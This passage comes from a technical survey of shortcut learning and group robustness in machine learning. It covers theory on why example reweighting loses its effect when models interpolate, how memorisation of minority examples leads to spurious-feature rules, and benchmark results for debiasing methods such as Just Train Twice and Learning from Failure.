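The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared error. Each gradient descent step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to θ. The example weights change the coefficients, but θ is always its starting value plus a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one θ of this form fits every label. Training with any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore reaches the same θ as ERM.

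Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, fixed example weights and group DRO all led to the same solution.

The result for logistic loss assumes that every example's weight stays above some positive minimum. If the training loss goes to zero and the direction of θ converges, it converges to the maximum-margin direction. The further assumption that each weight approaches a positive constant guarantees that the direction converges.

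The log w formula shows why the theorem needs a condition on the weights. If one example's relative weight kept growing as t², its margin shift would grow as 2 log t, as fast as the margins. Group DRO's weights settled in the six-digit experiment, but the theorem assumes that the weights settle and does not prove it for group DRO in general.

Zhai and colleagues also extended the squared-error result to very wide, fully connected networks. As width increases, the network behaves more like a linear model in its parameters, and the difference between its final predictions when trained with and without example weights shrinks to zero. The proof requires a small learning rate, a last layer initialised to zero and a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU. There is no matching result for logistic loss without a penalty, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation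 breaks down.

### Mild penalties do not help

A fixed L2 penalty lets the example weights affect the final solution, but Zhai and colleagues found that a weak penalty makes little difference in very wide networks. With squared error, if the average training loss falls below ε, the penalised model's predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by an amount on the order of √ε.

In the six-digit experiment with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, all three methods still fitted the data and reached the same solution. With a coefficient of 10, they no longer fitted the data and ended at different solutions.

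The guarantee for logistic loss is looser. The weighted network gives the same label as a maximum-margin model on every test input where the maximum-margin model's score exceeds C/√(−log 2ε), where ε is the training loss and C is an unspecified constant. Reducing the training loss from 0.01 to 0.000001 lowers this threshold only from 0.51C to 0.28C. The weights could still affect the labels of inputs that score below the threshold.

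Zhai and colleagues conclude that a penalty must be strong enough to make training performance significantly worse. Training accuracy need not fall much, though, because a penalty can keep the loss well above zero while the model still classifies nearly every training example correctly. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, a strong penalty improved group DRO's worst-group test accuracy and barely reduced average training accuracy.

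### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues argue that weights fail because of the loss function's exponential tail, not because of overparameterisation. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/m^k for some positive k, once an example's margin m is large enough.

For the two independently fitted examples, each margin now grows at the rate kw/m^(k+1). After long training it is approximately

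m(t) ≈ [k(k + 2) · w · t]^(1/(k+2))

The ratio of the two margins is then

m₂/m₁ = (w₂/w₁)^(1/(k+2))

The ratio does not depend on training time, so with k = 1 and a weight ratio of 62.5, the heavier example's margin stays about four times as large as the other's. For any separable dataset, Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the θ of length 1 that separates the data and minimises Σ wᵢ/mᵢ^k. This solution depends on the weights. Nacson and colleagues had already found that many losses with faster-than-polynomial tails lead to the maximum-margin separator, while losses with heavier tails do not.

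When k = 1, the exponent of one third makes the usual weights too weak. If one class has R times as many examples as the other, the two classes have equal influence on θ only when the rare examples have margins about R times as large, which requires a weight of R³. Wang and colleagues proved that weights close to R³ work well for two high-dimensional clusters of points. In one example, the weighted classifier's test error on balanced data went to zero as the dimension increased, while the maximum-margin separator's error stayed at 12.5% or more. For an imbalance of 62.5, however, R³ is about 244,000, and weights that large are likely to make training unstable.

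### Experiments with the polynomial loss

Wang and colleagues then trained neural networks without regularisation, continuing after training accuracy reached 100%. One task was to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training. The other was to classify hair colour in CelebA, using 2% of the training set, with group sizes of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33. They tried the usual weights and also stronger ones, made by raising the usual weights to the power 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for CelebA, the largest powers that allowed stable training. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs on test sets with equal numbers from each class or group.

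| Training | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, polynomial | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 79.6% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Usual weights | 79.3% | 80.7% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Stronger weights | 78.7% | 82.7% | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| Usual weights, early stopping | 84.9% | 84.0% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Stronger weights, early stopping | 85.1% | 85.9% | 61.2% | 63.5% |

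When training continued to interpolation, weights helped only with the polynomial loss, as the theory predicts. But without weights, the polynomial loss did worse than cross-entropy, so part of the gain only made up for that difference. The best interpolating result beat unweighted cross-entropy by 3.1 points on CelebA and 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy with the usual weights and early stopping did better than that on CelebA and almost as well on CIFAR-10.

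They also measured worst-group accuracy on CelebA, after tuning each method but still training to interpolation:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 43.1% |
| Cross-entropy, usual weights | 43.1% |
| Polynomial loss, stronger weights | 53.3% |
| Cross-entropy, group DRO | 60.4% |
| Polynomial loss, group DRO | 66.5% |
| Cross-entropy, subsampling | 72.1% |

Subsampling, which kept only 33 images per group, had the highest average, though its standard error was 8.6 points, compared with 1.5 to 2.9 for the other methods. The maximum-margin limit helps explain why discarding examples works when weighting them does not. Removing a majority example close to the boundary can change which separator has the largest margin, but giving it less weight cannot.

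Group DRO with cross-entropy was 17 points better than unweighted training, which does not fit the limit derived by Zhai and colleagues. The same gap appeared in Sagawa and colleagues' interpolating networks on Waterbirds. A likely reason is that real training is far too short to reach the limit. Group DRO, unlike fixed weighting, also keeps raising a group's weight while that group's loss is comparatively high, so the shift log w can grow with the margins for some time.

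### Additive and multiplicative corrections to the logits

Another option is to add a constant correction to the network's raw outputs, called logits, before calculating the loss, which subtracts a constant b from the margin m. Since e^(−(m − b)) = e^b · e^(−m), this is equivalent to a weight of e^b at large margins, so its effect fades in the same way.

A multiplicative correction replaces the margin m by cm, with a different factor c for each group. As training continues on two independently fitted examples, the ratio of c₁m₁ to c₂m₂ approaches 1, so m₂/m₁ approaches c₁/c₂. A factor of 1/4 for minority examples and 1 for majority examples would therefore give the minority four times the margin, and further training would not undo this.

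*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues, 2021) proves for linear models that multiplicative corrections lead to a separator with larger margins for minority classes. The paper combines multiplicative and additive corrections in the vector-scaling loss.

Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how far a finite training run can be from this limit. Plain cross-entropy reached 60.5%, a purely multiplicative correction 60.2%, and a purely additive one 66.9%. The tuned polynomial loss reached 67.3%. The vector-scaling loss reached 69.3% after a wider search for settings, but only 58.6% with settings close to the published recommendations.

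The additive correction may succeed because it is strong. In the usual form of this loss, the best setting shifts the margin by 3 × log 10, or about 6.9, which at large margins is equivalent to a weight of 1,000. A shift this large can still have an effect after 400 epochs. It may also be easier to train with than an actual weight of 1,000, because it does not multiply the gradient of a misclassified example by 1,000.

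### When the model cannot separate the data

Weights keep their effect if the model cannot fit every example. Xu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier's parameters then have two parts. One part comes from the examples that the classifier cannot separate, and it approaches a fixed value that depends on the weights. The other part grows in a maximum-margin direction that the weights do not affect.

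The usual weights may still not be the best ones. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the case of retraining only a network's last layer on new data, where the number of parameters is often similar to the number of examples. Let δ be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, and π the rare class's share of the data. For two bell-shaped clusters and squared error, the weight on the rare class that makes the error rates of both classes equal is

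(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, the usual weight is 4 but the best weight is 7. Once δ reaches 2π, no finite weight can make the error rates equal. In experiments on hair texture in CelebA, smaller retraining sets also needed larger weights. For the Gaussian clusters, optimal weighting had a much lower error than subsampling, because subsampling leaves fewer examples per parameter. Interpolating networks show the reverse pattern.

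### Heavy weights rely on few examples

Heavy weights have another drawback, which does not depend on interpolation. They make the solution depend strongly on a few examples, which may be unrepresentative. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, analysed this for two groups with n₁ and n₀ training examples. If the first group receives a share v of the total weight, the error due to the random choice of training examples is at most proportional to

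v²/n₁ + (1 − v)²/n₀

The random error is smallest when v equals the group's share of the training data, as in ERM. Increasing v brings the objective closer to the population of interest but also increases the random error. The value that minimises their bound on the total error lies between the group's share of the training data and its share of that population. As the groups grow, this value moves towards the population share.

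With more than two groups, the expression becomes the sum of v(g)²/n(g). On Waterbirds, giving all four groups equal weight makes this sum about seven times as large as under ERM, as if the training set had about 650 images instead of 4,795. The 56 waterbirds on land account for 73% of the equal-weight sum.

The analysis assumes a convex loss and a penalty strong enough to guarantee a single best solution, so it does not cover interpolating networks. The measured gains were also small. Asiaee and Aryan trained logistic regression to predict income from census records, using 500 examples of which 1% were women, and tested it on equal numbers of women and men. Accuracy was 82.1% without weights, 81.3% with full weights and 82.3% with intermediate ones. The methods differed more in stability, with a standard deviation between runs of 2.2 points for full weights and about half a point for the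 other two.

Asiaee and Aryan therefore recommend lighter weights than usual, whereas Stromberg and colleagues recommend heavier ones. Asiaee and Aryan aim to minimise the average loss on a population whose composition they know in advance, while Stromberg and colleagues aim to minimise the error on the worst class, even if that raises the error on the other class.

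## Theory: why the fitted solution memorises the minority

When a linear classifier can fit all its training data, gradient descent takes it towards the maximum-margin separator, whatever the example weights. After rescaling, this separator is the smallest θ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It fails on minority groups because a rule that uses the spurious attribute and memorises the exceptions can need smaller parameters than a rule that uses the core feature, even though both fit the data.

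### A linear model with room to memorise

In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with three kinds of input:

core value = y + noise with variance σc²

spurious value = a + noise with variance σs²

random values = N numbers, each with mean 0 and variance σz²/N

The random values represent the details that distinguish one photograph from another, and carry no information about the label or the spurious attribute. The vector zᵢ contains the random values of example i. Its squared length is close to σz² however large N is, and if N is much larger than the number of examples, the vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Adding a multiple of zᵢ to the classifier's parameters then changes the score for example i and hardly affects the score for any other training or test example.

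The part of θ that acts on the random values is a sum over the training examples, Σ αᵢ zᵢ, where zᵢ holds the random values of example i. Sagawa and colleagues say the classifier memorises example i if |αᵢ| is at least γ²/σz², where γ is a constant. A coefficient αᵢ shifts the example's score by about αᵢσz² and adds about αᵢ²σz² to the squared norm of θ. Raising one example's margin by b through memorisation therefore adds about b²/σz² to the squared norm.

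### The cost of each rule

Suppose first that the classifier ignores the core value and gives the spurious value a weight of 1. If σs is tiny, every majority example has a margin of about 1, as required. Each minority example has a margin of about −1, so the classifier has to memorise it and raise its margin by 2, at a cost of 4/σz². With k minority examples, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some separator of this kind satisfies

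‖θ‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ · k/σz²

where c₁ and c₂ are constants.

Now suppose that the classifier ignores the spurious value. The core value is equally reliable in all four groups, but its noise sometimes gives it the wrong sign. This happens with probability Φ(−1/σc), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or about 16% of the time when σc is 1. A larger weight on the core value only makes the margins of these examples more negative, so the classifier has to memorise them. They make up a fixed share of all n training examples, and every separator of this kind satisfies

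‖θ‖² ≥ c₃ · n/σz²

When k is a small enough fraction of n, the rule based on the spurious value has the smaller parameters. The full proof also covers classifiers that combine the two values. Neither bound depends on the example weights, because multiplying an example's loss does not change the margin it must reach.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem assumes that

- majority examples outnumber minority examples by at least 2,000 to 1
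- there are at least 100 minority examples
- σc² is at least 1
- σs² is at most 1/(16 log(100 · n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples
- σz² is at most n_maj/360,000.

If N is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group test error of at least 2/3, with high probability over the choice of training data. This bound applies to both ERM and reweighting, since both lead to that classifier.

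For comparison, Sagawa and colleagues removed the random values so that the classifier could not memorise. With σc² = 1, an exact spurious value, the same ratio of 2,000 to 1 and unlimited data in every group, reweighting gives a worst-group error of about 16%, below the bound of 1/4. Reweighting makes all groups count equally, so the spurious value provides no information about the label and the best linear rule uses only the core value.

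These conditions are much more extreme than those in any of the benchmarks. They require at least 200,000 majority examples, and at that size the standard deviation of the spurious noise can be at most about 0.06. Waterbirds has a majority share of 95%, a ratio of only 19 to 1. The limits probably reflect the proof method more than the real threshold, because the simulations described earlier produced the same failure with a majority share of 90%.

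Those simulations used random features instead of explicit random values, but Sagawa and colleagues found that the two set-ups behave similarly when the model is overparameterised. They differ for very small models because a classifier with only a few random features cannot represent the core rule well, whereas the linear classifier always receives the core value directly as an input.

### A count with Waterbirds sizes

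The group sizes of Waterbirds illustrate the two bounds. For illustration, we assume that the core feature misleads the classifier 16% of the time. The table compares the full training set with a subsampled one that keeps 56 images from each group.

| Training set | Images | To memorise with the spurious rule | To memorise with the core rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4,795 | 240 | about 760 |
| Four groups of 56 | 224 | 112 | about 36 |

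The spurious rule leaves fewer images to memorise on the full set, but the core rule leaves fewer on the balanced set. The two counts are equal when minority examples make up 16% of the data. This illustrates the bounds and is not a measurement, since nobody has counted how many Waterbirds images a network would have to memorise under either rule.

The count also weights all memorised images equally, although some add more to the squared weight norm than others. If the core value follows the model's normal distribution with σc = 1, the lowest-norm core rule adds about 0.46/σz² per training image. In units of 1/σz², that is about 2,200 on the full set, compared with 960 for the spurious rule (240 images at 4 each). On the balanced set, the core rule adds about 103 and the spurious rule 448, so the rule with the smaller norm still changes from the spurious rule to the core rule.

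Reweighting keeps all 4,795 images, so it changes none of these figures. Subsampling removes majority images that a classifier using the core rule would have had to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues tested subsampling on CelebA with large networks, keeping only 3.4% of the training data. Worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with more than 60% for large networks trained on all the data with reweighting.

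The assumption of a noisy core feature is harder to defend for photographs. A bird's appearance determines its label in Waterbirds, so a network that recognised birds perfectly would have nothing to memorise. If training still leads the network to use the shortcut, the number of memorised examples cannot fully explain why.

### Adding and removing example-specific noise

Bayat and colleagues (ICLR 2025) simulated data with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious feature whose value is five times as large. The model learned the spurious feature first, because a small weight on a large input has a big effect on the score.

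In the experiment described earlier, the model classified new minority examples correctly only if it had no random values to memorise. Bayat and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second spurious value. The model with random values did no better than chance on the smallest group, while the model without them again generalised well.

Their theorem describes the same two outcomes for a linear model trained with ERM, as the number of examples n grows and the L2 penalty shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/√n. The majority share only has to exceed 50.1%. If the random values vanish, the model classifies almost every new example correctly. Otherwise, its prediction on almost every new example matches the spurious attribute, so its accuracy on new minority examples goes to zero. For d random values with standard deviation σ and m majority examples, this second result requires

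d ≫ log n and γ ≫ σ√(d/m)

where γ is now the scale of the spurious value.

The proof in the December 2024 preprint does not fully support conditions this broad. Its last step relies on a theorem from *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). That theorem assumes that minority examples make up less than a tenth of the data and that d is at least a constant times k · log(3n), where k is the number of minority examples. When the minority grows with the dataset, this second requirement is much stronger than d ≫ log n. Some such requirement is necessary, because a linear model with far fewer random values than minority examples cannot memorise them all. The result is therefore secure only when the majority share is above 90% and the number of random values is this large. Waterbirds meets the first condition.

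### Why a perfect core feature can lose

Puli and colleagues analysed nearly the same data. Each input contains a core value equal to the label, a spurious value of size B and many random values with variance 1. A rule that uses only the core value needs a weight of 1, so its squared size is 1, and it has nothing to memorise. A rule that uses the spurious value needs a weight of only 1/B but has to memorise k exceptions. Ignoring the small effects of memorised examples on one another and on the majority, its squared size is about

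1/B² + 4k/d

This is less than 1 when B is large and d is well above 4k. The maximum-margin separator can therefore rely on the spurious value even though this requires memorising k examples, while the core rule requires no memorisation.

Memorising few examples is thus only one way to keep the parameters small. In the 2020 model, the core rule needs large parameters because it is noisy and leaves many examples to memorise. In this model, it needs them because the core value is small compared with the spurious one. The second explanation fits photographs better, since a background fills much of the image and a pretrained network may represent it strongly.

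The theorem accounts for the effects that this estimate ignores. If d ≥ C₁ · k · log(3n) and B > C₂√(d/k), for constants C₁ and C₂, then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the maximum-margin separator relies more on the spurious value than on the core value, and its accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. The proof uses a classifier that adds up the random values of the minority examples, each multiplied by its label. This raises the minority margins in proportion to d, but its random effect on the majority margins grows only as √d, so with enough random values the classifier can fit the minority examples and still fit the majority.

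Puli and colleagues also trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 input values, B = 10 and a majority share of 90%. After 50,000 epochs, it fitted the training data perfectly, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. On new examples, its accuracy was about 90% when the spurious value matched the label and about 30% when it did not.

Puli and colleagues proved that the effect can occur in a model with fewer parameters than training examples, which they describe as shortcut learning without overparameterisation. The model is still overparameterised in the sense used here, because it can classify every training example correctly. The ratio of parameters to examples is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can memorise its exceptions.

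### Whether either cause does harm alone

Bayat and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from the combination of spurious correlations and memorisation. They claim only that a spurious correlation alone does not always lead to poor generalisation, not that it is always harmless. Their simulation supports this claim, but it depends on the core value being perfect.

With a noisy core value, ERM can fail badly without memorising anything. Take the 2020 model with no random values, σc = 1, an exact spurious value and a majority share of 95%. With unlimited data, ERM learns the true odds of each label, whose logarithm is

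2 · (core value) + a · log 19

Since log 19 is about 2.9, the classifier gets a minority example right only if the example's core value exceeds about 1.5 in the direction of the correct label. That happens 32% of the time, so the minority error is 68%. Reweighting removes the second term and reduces the error to about 16%. Here the correlation alone causes ERM to fail, and reweighting works because the model cannot memorise.

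Memorisation can also do harm without a spurious correlation. Bayat and colleagues trained regression models to predict a noisy target from one core feature and a set of example-specific random values, until the training loss was below 10⁻⁶. When the random values had a standard deviation of 0.0001, the model learned the true function and used them only to fit the remaining noise. At 0.001, it relied on them so heavily that it learned the function only partially. Without the random values, its curve bent sharply to pass through every noisy target, and it predicted poorly between the training points.

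These cases suggest that memorisation is a better explanation for the failure of reweighting than for ERM's use of shortcuts. ERM can adopt a shortcut because the shortcut is informative or easy to learn. Memorisation then removes the training errors that would have pushed the model towards the core feature, so reweighting can no longer amplify them.

Measurements on Waterbirds are consistent with this account. Bayat and colleagues found that training on an image of a waterbird on land influenced the model's prediction for that image somewhat less under group DRO than under ERM, and less still under their own method, memorisation-aware training.

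### A simple shortcut and a complex core feature

All the results so far concern linear models, in which the core feature is as simple as the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analysed a two-layer ReLU network trained on data whose core feature no linear model can use. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are equal, so neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is the shortcut, which matches the label except in a share λ of examples. The remaining entries are random.

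At first, the network's weights on both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with d. Once the network relies on the shortcut, majority examples have large margins and contribute little to further training, so the weight on the shortcut grows more slowly and the weight on the core feature almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when the network trains for about as many steps as it would need to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut.

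Training uses new examples at every step, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise. The result therefore adds to the evidence that a shortcut can dominate without memorisation. However, it assumes an extreme majority, because λ has to shrink faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer.

When λ stays fixed, the outcome can be different. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough minority share, several neurons began to learn the core feature around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Other neurons kept using the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have not proved this for a whole network, but they analysed a simplified version with a single neuron. Once the shortcut has reached a stable strength, the core feature grows exponentially at the rate

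2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is 0.28 for a minority share of 5%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. If the core feature starts with a strength of 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after about 18, 59 and 404 units of time respectively, where one unit is 1/(learning rate) steps. A small minority therefore delays the core feature but does not prevent the network from learning it.

Memorisation could turn this delay into a permanent failure. In the simplified model, errors on minority examples produce half of the core feature's growth and keep the shortcut from growing stronger. If a network that trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset memorised its minority examples during the delay, these errors would disappear. The shortcut would start growing again, which would also reduce the majority's contribution to the core feature. This argument goes beyond the proof, which does not include memorisation,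 but it would explain why a network might learn the core feature from a continuous supply of new data and not from a fixed dataset.

### Input noise in a neural network

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) tested how noise affects a neural network trained on a two-class version of Colored MNIST. The network learned the colour quickly, and the shape of the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on colour. This resembles the result of Bayat and colleagues, but the explanation may differ. Pixel noise obscures a digit's shape more than its colour, because a network can average colour over many pixels, so the core feature, shape, may have become harder to learn.

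Smaller batches reduced reliance on colour. Li and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation in which training on the full dataset at once strengthens the part of the network that uses the shortcut, while training on small random batches strengthens the part that uses the core feature. They assume that these two parts already exist and are separate. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw this division in their simulations, but neither paper proves that it arises in general.

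### What makes a feature easy to learn

Researchers have measured how easy a feature is to learn in several ways. Fazla and Hashemi treat it as an unspecified strength. Bombari and Mondelli call the spurious part of an input simple if it varies mainly along a few directions. When they transformed the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs to spread this variation more evenly, regression models relied less on the background. Their theory does not require an extreme majority.

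Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks on data that form clusters, with large clusters for bias-aligned examples and small ones for bias-conflicting examples. Directions associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, which means that the network learns them faster. They also have more influence on the final solution. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, all at distance 1 from the origin, a cluster with share π of the data receives the weight

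π / (V + π)

where V is the average variance within clusters. Take two large clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two small ones with 2.5% each. When V is 1, a large cluster has about 13 times the weight of a small one. When V is 0.01, it has only 1.4 times the weight. The large clusters dominate because the examples within each cluster vary, and not just because there are more of them.

This result assumes squared error and an effectively unlimited number of examples, so it does not involve memorisation. Lim and colleagues use it to argue that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. They considered a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which stops margins from growing without limit. As this penalty becomes very strong, the logistic-loss solution approaches the squared-error solution, which still favours the large clusters.

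This seems to conflict with another theorem by Puli and colleagues, which shows that when there are more examples than input dimensions, a linear classifier with the same margin on every training example must rely on the core value alone. The results differ because equal margins are possible when the core value is perfect, but generally not when the data form scattered clusters. Controlling margins should therefore help most when the core feature is reliable and easy to extract from the input.

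Lim and colleagues also found that, for a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels matched the network's fastest-learned directions better than the true labels did. However, they identified the shortcut labels from the network's own test predictions, so some of this agreement may result from how the labels were chosen.

### When random details carry information

The linear models treat an example's peculiar details as pure noise, so in these models memorising them can never help with a new example. In real data, such details can be informative. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) analyses data in which the noise differs between classes, and finds that networks can learn useful features from this noise and classify rare types of example more accurately. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's finding that memorised ImageNet examples help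 with similar test images. Memorising the plumage of one waterbird in a forest might likewise help a network recognise another bird of the same species. The theory probably overstates the failure where minority examples resemble one another, and is most accurate where they share little besides the core feature that the network has not learned.

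## Benchmarks of methods that must find the bias-conflicting examples themselves

Reweighting and group DRO require a group label for every training example. Labelling thousands of photographs or comments for a spurious attribute is expensive, and researchers may not know which attribute to label. Many methods therefore first train an auxiliary model, in the hope that it will learn the shortcut and misclassify the examples that contradict it. They then train a second model with more weight on the misclassified examples, called the error set.

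Memorisation can cause problems at both steps. If the auxiliary model memorises the bias-conflicting examples, it no longer misclassifies them, so they are left out of the error set. If the final model memorises those that remain, their loss falls almost to zero, so the extra weight has little to amplify.

Suppose an auxiliary model for Waterbirds fits 90% of the 240 bias-conflicting images and misclassifies 1% of the 4,555 bias-aligned ones. The error set then contains 24 bias-conflicting images and about 46 bias-aligned ones. Only about a third of the upweighted images are bias-conflicting, and the other 216 bias-conflicting images get no more weight than a typical landbird on land. If the auxiliary model fits every image, the error set is empty and the second round is equivalent to ERM.

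### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a simple version of this approach, known as JTT:

1. Train an auxiliary model with ERM and stop after T epochs.
2. Collect the error set E, which contains every training example that the model misclassifies.
3. Make a larger training set that includes each example in E λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a new model on this set with ERM.

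The new model therefore minimises

λ · Σ ℓᵢ(θ) over examples in E + Σ ℓᵢ(θ) over all other examples

Stopping after T epochs is meant to keep the error set from becoming empty. On Waterbirds, T = 60 and λ = 100 worked best. Worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 but fell when T was much lower or higher. On CelebA, T = 1 and λ = 50 worked best.

Besides early stopping, both networks had a strong L2 penalty, with a coefficient of 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. As described earlier, such a penalty makes ERM misclassify many minority examples even in the training set, which is useful in an auxiliary model. In the second round, the penalty helps the extra weights keep their effect.

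The table gives worst-group accuracy. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss on the fraction of training examples with the highest current loss. Only group DRO used group labels for the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
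| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It reduced average accuracy most on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

### Contents of the error set

Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to check what the auxiliary models had found. Their figures for Waterbirds imply an error set of roughly 260 images:

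| Group | Training images | Images in the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | about 4 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | about 69 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | about 136 |

The auxiliary model found most of the waterbirds on land but missed more than 60% of the landbirds on water. Over half of the error set consisted of waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned.

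These apparent false alarms were useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead upweighted exactly the bias-conflicting images, using the true labels, it reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT. This is probably because waterbirds and blond people are rare classes, so a model also needs more weight on their bias-aligned members, and part of JTT's success comes from balancing the classes.

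The same pattern appears on other datasets. About three-quarters of the CelebA error set were blond women. On CivilComments, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, and non-toxic comments were rare in the error set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simple class balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. On MultiNLI, the error set contained about 30% of the training data, and the worst group was only 2.2 times as common in the error set as in the training data. JTT's improvement over ERM was also smallest on MultiNLI.

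The choice of individual images mattered little. Replacing each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

Keeping the error set fixed was important, however. In one variant, Liu and colleagues recomputed it from the final model's mistakes during the second round. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they did this every 10 epochs, 72.1% every 20 epochs and 88.6% every 50 epochs. One likely explanation is that an example leaves the set and loses its extra weight once the final model fits it. CVaR DRO has the same weakness because it reselects the high-loss examples at every step. On Waterbirds, it gave extra weight to as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.

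### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure*, often shortened to LfF, trains the auxiliary and final networks at the same time. The auxiliary network minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. As q approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p. As explained earlier, this loss reduces the influence of examples that the network gets wrong. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.05 has only 12% of its usual gradient, while one with p = 0.99 keeps almost all of it.

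The final network uses ordinary cross-entropy but multiplies each example's loss by

W = CE(auxiliary) / [CE(auxiliary) + CE(final)]

where CE is each network's cross-entropy loss on that example. Suppose that the auxiliary network gives the correct label of a bias-conflicting image a probability of 0.05 and the final network gives it 0.6. The losses are 3.0 and 0.51, so the weight is 0.85. If the auxiliary network later memorises the image and its probability rises to 0.99, the weight falls to 0.02. Memorisation therefore removes the example's influence here too, although there is no explicit error set to empty.

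An experiment with an ordinary auxiliary network shows how much this matters. The table gives accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation, after training on data in which 1% of examples are bias-conflicting. The two versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 use different kinds of corruption.

| Dataset | ERM | LfF, ordinary loss in auxiliary | LfF, generalised loss in auxiliary |
|---|---|---|---|
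| Colored MNIST | 50.3% | 49.9% | 74.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 1 | 22.7% | 25.2% | 41.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, version 2 | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.3% |

With the ordinary loss, almost all of the improvement disappeared. The paper attributes this to the auxiliary network partly learning the digits, so memorisation may not be the only cause. On hair colour in CelebA, the full method raised accuracy on bias-conflicting test images from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%.

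*Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (2021) points out that any score based on the auxiliary model's probability for the correct label has this weakness, because overparameterised networks eventually give the correct label a high probability on bias-conflicting examples too. It proposes combining the scores of two auxiliary models from several epochs, so that the result does not depend on a single moment in training.

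LfF did less well in an independent test on speech. *EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 debiasing methods on recognising emotions in recordings. For each emotion, one gender had 20 times as many training recordings as the other. The study measured the gap between women and men in how often the model detected emotions that were present. On a podcast dataset, with one of two pretrained speech models, LfF reduced the gap only from 0.19 to 0.18, while reweighting with true gender labels reduced it to 0.08. On recordings of actors, LfF reduced it from 0.28 to 0.27 and reweighting reduced it to 0.17.

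They trained all models to convergence, which could have let the auxiliary model memorise rare recordings. But they trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen speech model, and reweighting with true labels still worked, so memorisation was probably limited. Gender may not have been an easy enough shortcut for LfF to detect. LfF did better with the other speech model, reducing the gap on the podcast dataset from 0.18 to 0.14.

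### Group labels for tuning

JTT and LfF do not need group labels for the training set, but their published results depend on group labels for the validation set. Liu and colleagues tuned each method twice, once for average and once for worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
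|---|---|---|---|---|
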